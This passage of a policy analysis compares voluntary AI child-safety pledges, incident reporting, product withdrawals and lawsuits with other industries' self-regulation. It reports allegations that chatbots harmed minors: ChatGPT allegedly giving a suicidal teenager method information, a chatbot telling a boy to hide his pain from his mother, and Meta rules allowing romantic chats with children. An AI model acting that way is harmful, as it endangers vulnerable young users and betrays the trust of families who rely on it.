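OpenAI received the top score, and the scores run to the end of 2024. By then, its systems were allegedly already flagging Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. If his parents' allegations are true, a company can document its promises better than all its competitors and still fail a child badly.

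Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments tailored to what each company does, with a public report after, for example, six months. They point out that a separate set of 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse followed some of this advice.

### The White House accord of September 2026

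President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House on September 29, 2026, according to Noovo Info's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies also agreed to oversight by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

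The pledge of outside audits goes further than the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. Its added value depends on who chooses the auditors, what they check and how much of their reports the public sees. The same is true of the compulsory audits under California's Adam's Law.

The accord concerns the most powerful models and is not a child-safety code. A parent would learn little from a clean audit of a company's controls on dangerous capabilities, because a companion app with a romantic persona may run on a small, fairly old model.

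Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", meaning no law punishes a company for ignoring it. However, Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

### The children's charter signed in Paris

The Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children came out of a coalition that France launched with Spain and Kenya in July 2026. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026), the coalition has 18 member states and several UN agencies, including UNICEF. Companies signed the charter at the Paris Peace Forum on November 10. OpenAI has confirmed that it signed, and Loupia's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (2026) reported that Anthropic was due to sign.

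The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had announced that AI companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before their models reached children. That would have been close to the third-party certification that American toys need. But the word "certification" does not appear in the charter, according to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026). The newspaper is written entirely by AI, so its account deserves some caution, though it quotes the charter directly. Under the charter, the companies test their own models before release "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant).

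The three French words after "lorsque" ("when") let a company decide that a test isn't relevant, whereas a toy maker must check a rattle for small parts.

The charter is more definite about research. Three of the five parts in the contents list of Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) deal with independent research or evaluation methods. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, OpenAI pledges $2 million to the coalition's research network. The company says the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish their findings even if negative or inconclusive.

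Outsiders can check whether OpenAI pays the money and whether the studies appear. But the amount is only a tenth of the Youth AI Safety Institute's starting annual budget. Researchers may need the companies' chat logs more than their money, so a promise to hand over anonymised logs by a fixed date would probably do more for children than another $2 million.

Readers can easily confuse the charter with several other texts that appeared at about the same time. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), launched on the same day, is a general statement on children's rights that also covers infant mortality and schooling. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call has no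 effective means of enforcement. In early December several developers agreed to Britain's ten Dumfries House Principles on "human-centred" AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

The table compares the three main pledges with American toy law.

| Question | Safety by Design (2024) | White House accord (2026) | Children's charter (2026) | Toys (US) |
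|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | 11 companies that volunteered | Six companies that volunteered | Companies that volunteered, including OpenAI | Every maker and importer |
| What is the standard? | Nine sub-principles on child sexual abuse and exploitation | Four points on controls and audits of advanced models | Shared principles for safe, age-appropriate AI | Published limits and tests for known hazards |
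| Who checks? | The company, with no verification by Thorn | The company and independent auditors | The company tests where relevant, and researchers study effects separately | An independent laboratory that the regulator has accepted |
| What follows failure? | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out | No legal penalty so far | No legal penalty | No legal sale, or a recall and possible penalties after sale |

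Thorn also publishes its reports on a schedule, so a signatory could replace its model the day after answering the survey and would not have to say anything more until the next report.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

None of these reporting arrangements uncovered what is probably the best-documented gap between a company's public promises and its private rules. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

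Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, said the examples were wrong and contradicted its policies, and admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

By then Meta had signed both the 2023 White House commitments, which included a general promise to protect children, and the Safety by Design principles. It may not have broken the wording of either. The White House promise was too vague, and the principles dealt mainly with sexual images and exploitation, so it was arguable whether they covered a flirtatious chatbot. Wang and colleagues couldn't have discovered the rules because their study excluded leaked documents and press reports.

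Public pressure led to changes within weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 attorneys general wrote to warn AI companies about harm to children. At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers or have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced parental controls for those characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them altogether until a new version was ready.

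Meta fixed a bad rule in days, far faster than any legislature could have, but only after a leak put it under pressure. A company that handles its documents more carefully might never face that pressure. Meta can also reverse voluntary restrictions whenever attention moves elsewhere.

### Social networks, food advertising and chemicals

Other industries have used pledges for decades, and researchers have measured the results more thoroughly than anyone has for AI.

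**Social networks.** In February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace and Google, signed the EU's Safer Social Networking Principles, and others joined later. The seven principles covered matters such as privacy settings and ways to report abuse. Each company wrote its own statement of how it would apply them, and the European Commission then paid independent researchers to check. The researchers opened accounts as minors and tried the sites' settings and reporting tools, much as testers now do with chatbots.

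In the first round, published in 2010, 40% of the companies made minors' profiles visible only to friends by default, and about a third replied to users who asked for help. In a second round, in 2011, researchers tested 14 sites and found this default on only two, Bebo and MySpace. Most of the tested sites therefore lacked a simple protection two years after signing. The two rounds covered different sets of sites, so the figures don't show a decline.

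The companies had some excuse, because the text listed private profiles as one possible measure and did not strictly require them. The outside tests made the weakness public, but the Commission could only express disappointment and ask for a better pledge. Britain's Children's Code later required high privacy by default, and companies that ignore it risk a fine.

Under an American initiative that began in 2006, large food companies promised to advertise only healthier products in media aimed at children under 12. A company typically counted a programme as aimed at children only if children under 12 made up at least 35% of the audience. Under that threshold, the pledge wouldn't cover a talent show watched by a million children and three million adults, because children would be only 25% of the audience. For the first seven years, each company used its own definition of healthier food.

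*Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) compared advertisements on children's television before and after the pledges. In 2013, 80.5% of the foods advertised were still in the least healthy category, with no significant improvement since self-regulation began. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance with voluntary codes, while independent studies showed that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food.

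Both sets of findings can be true, because a company can fully keep a narrow promise and barely change what children see. Chatbot companies could do the same, for example by reporting how often their chatbots refuse explicit requests but not how often they miss indirect signs of distress.

Laws appear to have worked better than company pledges. Chile restricted the advertising of unhealthy food to children in 2016. Dillman Carpentier, Correa and colleagues (2020) estimated that exposure to such advertising on television then fell by 44% among preschool children and 58% among adolescents. The study had no comparison country, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

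**Chemicals.** In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. For the programme's first decade or so, members assessed their own compliance and the association did not punish those that fell short.

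King and Lenox (2000) used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Members tended to be larger companies with well-known brands, and they polluted more than others in their sectors. After the programme began, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the analysis suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little of the work.

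Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%.

So the same programme seems to have worked for accidents and failed for pollution, probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, pledges should work better for some chatbot harms than others. A teenager's death brings lawsuits and headlines, so a company has its own reasons to improve crisis referrals. But a child who spends three hours a night with a companion chatbot raises the company's usage figures, while the family bears most of the harm. A promise to discourage that kind of use therefore needs an outside check much more.

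### The case for pledges

A company can start acting on a pledge immediately, for example by improving its crisis referrals, whereas Adam's Law gives operators of existing chatbots until 2029 to complete their first audit.

Companies also know things lawmakers don't, such as which safeguards fail in long conversations and how many harmless questions a stricter filter would block. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and focus on aims other than avoiding legal trouble. A legislature that acts too early may lock in the wrong rule. New York's ban on using old personal details, which has no exception for a child's safety, may turn out to be an example.

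A company can apply one pledge to all its users, including children in countries with no chatbot law. In the United States, a company can also pledge to limit flattery or romantic role-play, even though a court might find that the First Amendment bars a state from requiring those limits.

A good voluntary rule can become the basis for a compulsory one. The American toy standard was voluntary until Congress made it mandatory in 2008. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

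OpenAI says it wants laws as well as pledges. In November it supported legislation with regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability". Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (June 2026) calls for an international institute on the safety of AI for young people and says that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or children. An established company may be able to afford regulation more easily than its smaller competitors, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

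The usual worry is that pledges delay laws. Politicians can present a signing ceremony as action, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant change when a company has changed nothing. Duball interprets the September accord as a sign that the United States will keep letting the biggest developers regulate themselves. Campaigners quoted by Save the Children want respect for children's rights to become "a condition of doing business".

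How much the delay matters depends on whether Congress would otherwise have passed a strict chatbot law this year. If not, children have lost little from a weak pledge. But if a pledge leads lawmakers to drop a bill that would have passed, children are left with a promise that a company can withdraw instead of an enforceable rule.

### When voluntary rules have worked

Britain's salt reduction programme is one of the better examples. From 2006 the government's Food Standards Agency set voluntary numerical targets for salt in more than 80 types of food, from bread to crisps. The agency monitored progress, and campaigners named the brands that lagged behind. Researchers measured salt in people's urine, so the result didn't depend on companies' own reports. He, Brinsden and MacGregor (2014) found that average salt intake fell by 15% between 2001 and 2011, from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day.

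In 2011 a new government introduced a looser arrangement that let companies choose their own pledges and report on them. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) found that the annual fall in daily salt intake then shrank from 0.20 to 0.11 grams for men and from 0.12 to 0.07 grams for women. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because companies had already made the easiest cuts. The comparison is still useful because the country and the industry stayed the same while the checking became weaker.

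American nuclear power companies went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose experts inspect and grade every plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the companies cooperated because one more serious accident anywhere could have ruined them all. A bad grade could also affect a plant's insurance costs, and a government regulator could shut the plant down.

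In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a voluntary industry body, then told the owner's board that the company's management was failing, and its top executives soon left. INPO achieved this with the backing of a regulator that had already shown it was willing to act.

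In both cases, someone other than the individual company set the standard and measured the result. Nearly all the important companies took part, and those that did badly risked a penalty. In the salt programme, the main penalty was bad publicity. That was enough, probably because companies could cut salt gradually without customers noticing. A chatbot company that stops its product from flattering teenagers may lose users straight away, so bad publicity alone is less likely to be enough.

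Outside teams have already built tests that count how often chatbots fail to refer users in crisis to help and how often they try to manipulate users who say goodbye. Companies could agree to have an independent body run these tests after every major update. Getting companies to take part is harder, because those whose companion apps have the worst results have the least reason to volunteer.

The businesses that chatbot companies depend on could penalize them without waiting for a law. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models after the Kumma bear failed safety tests, and Amazon now decides which AI toys it will sell. Apple and Google could require any companion app in their stores to publish independent test results before it admits teenagers. They would then be unelected regulators with their own products to protect, since Google also makes Gemini.

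## After release: incident reports, recalls and lawsuits

Some chatbots will harm children despite testing and company pledges, so harm also has to be detected after release. A doctor who suspects that a medicine has hurt a child can report it to a regulator. Most countries have no equivalent system for chatbots, so harm mostly comes to light by chance, and courts handle much of what a regulator would handle for medicines.

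### How harm comes to light

Parents uncovered many of the best-known cases by reading a child's conversations after the child died. Andrews covered the 2025 Senate hearing on chatbots and noted that another family sued Character.AI the same day over the suicide of a 13-year-old.

Parents may have to wait for evidence of a chatbot's role in a child's death, and may then struggle to recognise it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father blames ChatGPT. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that police examined the boy's devices and left the family without information for three months. His father said that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, KQED, 2026). An ordinary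 self-harm filter would not flag either word.

Journalists and campaigners find other problems, as Reuters did with Meta's internal rules and PIRG did with talking toys. But the company usually has the evidence first. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI published the figure voluntarily and did not say how many of those people were minors.

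### The route of a suspected drug reaction

Suppose a nine-year-old develops liver damage a week after starting a new medicine. Her doctor or parents can report it to the FDA without proving that the medicine caused it. If the doctor tells the manufacturer instead, the company must report the reaction to the FDA within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected.

FDA analysts then look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one drug. If liver failure makes up 20 of 1,000 reports about that drug (2%) but only 0.2% of reports about all others, the ratio is 10, and the analysts have a reason to examine the cases. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction, since a news story can prompt a rush of reports.

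Incident reports can lead to quick action. American babies began receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection, in 1998. By July 1999 officials had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. They suspended the vaccine's use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000.

However, doctors don't report most adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A reporting system for chatbot harms would probably miss even more, because a child's medical record lists the medicines she takes but not the chatbots she uses.

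| Step | Suspected drug reaction (US) | Suspected chatbot harm (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | A doctor, patient or parent | A parent, journalist, campaigner or the company |
| Who takes reports? | FDA | No dedicated body, though consumer protection agencies accept complaints |
| What must the company pass on? | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | No general duty to report individual cases |
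| Who compares products? | FDA | Nobody routinely |

### What chatbot companies must report

California's annual reports on crisis referrals will be the closest American equivalent, but they don't start until July 2027. Each operator will report how many referrals it made in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

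The referral count will be easy to misread. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 users in crisis, and one refers 9,000 of them to help while the other refers 3,000. The second operator's lower number could make its users look less troubled, even though its chatbot is far worse at referring them. The office would also need an estimate of missed cases, perhaps from experts who review a random sample of conversations.

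The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't require the office to publish them. Incidents involving a companion app that runs on a small, older model might not have to be reported. Volunteers keep public databases of AI incidents, but these rely heavily on news reports, so a harm that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear.

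### Character.AI withdraws a product from minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. In the meantime, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit. Minors could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. The company combined its own age-prediction model with outside age checks to identify minors.

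This was in effect a product withdrawal, though no authority had ordered it. Character.AI could switch off the feature in every account it believed belonged to a child, so how well the withdrawal worked depended on how well the company could identify children.

There is little evidence on compliance. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the company held more than 21 million American accounts a year later, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Those accounts don't prove that the ban failed, because minors could keep an account for the other features. The 2.1 million also excludes children who had entered an adult's birth date. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general complained that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete and could be circumvented (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer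 Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A count of the minors who still got past the restrictions would show how serious the problem is, but none seems to be public.

Nobody appears to have tracked where the teenagers went either. A Pew survey taken in the weeks before the withdrawal found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI. Repeating it would show how many had left, but not whether they had moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

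Some teenagers probably took the loss of their Character.AI chats hard. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, adult users described something like grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum for the app posted links to suicide-prevention services. Character.AI was therefore sensible to limit teenagers' access gradually, as doctors do when they taper some medicines instead of stopping them at once.

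A product's owner can reverse a voluntary withdrawal at any time. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose bid was worth over $32 million, to buy its app, brand and models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the new owner as committed to the company's safety standards. From 2027, reopening the old product to minors could break new laws in New York and California, but children in many other places have only that assurance.

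The original plan would also have sold users' private chats, including children's. The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete them, Duncan reports. States objected, and Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of user data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The final deal excludes minors' accounts and data (24matins, *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite*, 2026). The court hearing on whether to approve the deal is dated December 7 and 8 in Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

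### Can an authority order a chatbot off the market?

Italy has used data protection law to restrict chatbots. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of an age check. It fined the company €5 million in 2025. The authority issued a similar order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy options and asking users about their age.

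These orders took effect within days, much faster than a lawsuit would. To bring ChatGPT back, OpenAI had to fix its handling of data, but it didn't have to show that the chatbot's replies were safe for a 13-year-old. It also added an age check, which a child could pass by lying.

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities act more directly, by ordering a company to withdraw an AI system that breaks the Act and endangers people's health. They could use this power against a companion chatbot that exploited children's age in a way likely to cause significant harm, though no authority seems to have used it against a companion chatbot yet. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act, but only if that Act covers the chatbot.

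No American agency has a recall power written for chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission can get strong remedies through settlements and the courts. In 2022, for example, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms it had built with data collected illegally from children. Levy reports that penalties under New York's new law can include shutting a chatbot down. The state's attorney general would have to win in court first.

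### Is a chatbot a product?

In the United States, most disputes about harm from chatbots therefore become lawsuits, and the families' chances depend partly on whether a chatbot is legally a product. If it is, a family can win by showing that the chatbot was defective and the defect caused the injury. If it's a service, the family generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

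In a court filing, Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability law doesn't cover intangible content (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026)). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, who was hearing Megan Garcia's case in Florida, allowed product claims about defects in the app's design, such as a missing age check, but not about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025)).

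OpenAI also says it provides a service, Focal News reports, and the California court handling most of the cases against it doesn't appear to have ruled on the point. The March verdict against Meta and YouTube suggests the families could lose this argument and still win. The court declined to extend product liability to platforms, but the jury found the companies negligent, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The Raines' complaint, filed by Edelson PC, allows for this by accusing OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under both product liability and negligence.

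European law is clearer. A directive that EU countries had to adopt by December 9, 2026, defines software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. But it excludes mere information, such as the text of an e-book, and a company could argue that a chatbot's advice is also information.

### Are its replies protected speech?

Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier ones that blamed songs, films and video games for someone's death. American courts had dismissed those suits because the First Amendment protects both an artist's right to make such works and the public's right to receive them.

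Judge Conway was not persuaded, ruling that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. But she left the question open, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The case then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

The two sides disagree about whether a chatbot's messages can be protected speech if no person wrote them. The argument against protection is that a songwriter means something by a lyric, but nobody at Character Technologies wrote or read the messages to Sewell Setzer. The argument for protection is that a teenager who asks a chatbot about evolution has an interest in the answer even if no person wrote it, and a government that could freely punish chatbot replies could suppress that answer.

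Families can avoid part of this problem by suing over the app's design. For example, they can claim that the app should have checked a user's age, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But the most serious allegation is often about what the chatbot said, such as telling a boy to hide his pain from his mother.

Websites can usually rely on another defence, a 1996 law known as Section 230, which protects them from liability for what their users post. It is harder to apply to chatbots because the operator's own system produces the reply. Character Technologies did not rely on it in Garcia's case.

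### How a family proves cause

A family suing over a death has to show that it would probably not have happened without the company's failure, and usually also that the company could have foreseen that kind of harm. OpenAI disputes the second point in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

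In the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the boy to loved ones, crisis lines or other help more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. His parents' lawyers point to hundreds of flagged messages and to the information ChatGPT allegedly gave him about methods. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case a jury would have to decide whether the referrals were adequate when ChatGPT also gave him that information, and whether he would have lived if it had refused.

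Lawyers in drug cases can often use statistics to argue that a drug caused an injury. If patients who take a drug are *R* times as likely to suffer an injury as similar people who don't, the share of injuries among those patients that the drug caused is roughly (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*. At *R* = 1.5 the share is a third. It passes one half only when *R* is above 2, so some American courts treat a doubled risk as the threshold for finding that the drug "more likely than not" caused one patient's injury. FDA's review of antidepressants found a doubled rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is almost exactly at that threshold.

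No comparable figure exists for chatbots and suicide. Families have to rely on the chat logs and on experts, who can interpret the same log differently.

### Rulings and settlements so far

Character Technologies and Google settled several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms in January 2026. They settled before any trial and without admitting wrongdoing (OpenClassActions, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 (Frances and Pierre, 2026).

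In February 2026 a California court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By December there were 33, Focal News reports. One judge now manages the questions they share, so each family doesn't have to fight separately over the same company documents. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the Habib case to join them. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

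| Who sued | Company | Filed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia | Character Technologies and Google | October 2024 | Most claims survived in May 2025, then a settlement in January 2026 |
| The Raine family | OpenAI | August 2025 | Coordinated with other cases, no verdict |
| Florida | OpenAI | June 2026 | No verdict |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | October 2026 | No verdict |

No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot company is liable for a child's death.

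### The Federal Trade Commission and the eight states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention.

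The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It can compel companies to give answers that no parent or researcher could get. It does not appear to have published its findings yet, and these studies can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, and they cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of that message. They also accuse OpenAI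 of collecting children's data without proper consent.

These are consumer protection cases, so the states have an easier task than the families. In general, a state can win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. The states want court orders to change ChatGPT, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, a demand that has little to do with children. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the group with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

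Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's defence that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to harmful content and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI also says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk, because if 1% of teenage users spent 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, as Adam Raine allegedly did, they would add only about two minutes to it.

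### What lawsuits do well and badly

Lawsuits are an effective way to make information public. The public knows about the self-harm flags on Raine's messages and the alleged change to ChatGPT's instructions because his parents sued. The Illinois Attorney General says Garcia's case also led several states to investigate Character.AI, and that they identified possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

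A settlement can stop a lawsuit from making more information public. Families may have good reasons to settle, such as needing the money or wanting to avoid a trial about their child's death, but other parents won't learn what witnesses would have said under oath. By contrast, when the FDA adds a warning to a drug's label, every doctor can read it.

Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. Senator Josh Hawley told the 2025 hearing that companies wouldn't change until they were "subject to a jury", Andrews reported, but Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors before any trial, 13 months after Garcia sued. That is still a long time for a child using the product, and the Raines have now waited longer without a verdict.

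Compensation varies by company. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, is raising just over $50 million from the sale of its app and a $20 million licence to Disney. Families who still have claims against it may have to share what is left with other creditors. OpenAI and Google are less likely to go bankrupt, so how much a family recovers may depend on whose chatbot the child used.

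OpenAI says it would rather work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This argument serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it has some merit, because a court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind the maker of a small companion app, even one with far worse safeguards.
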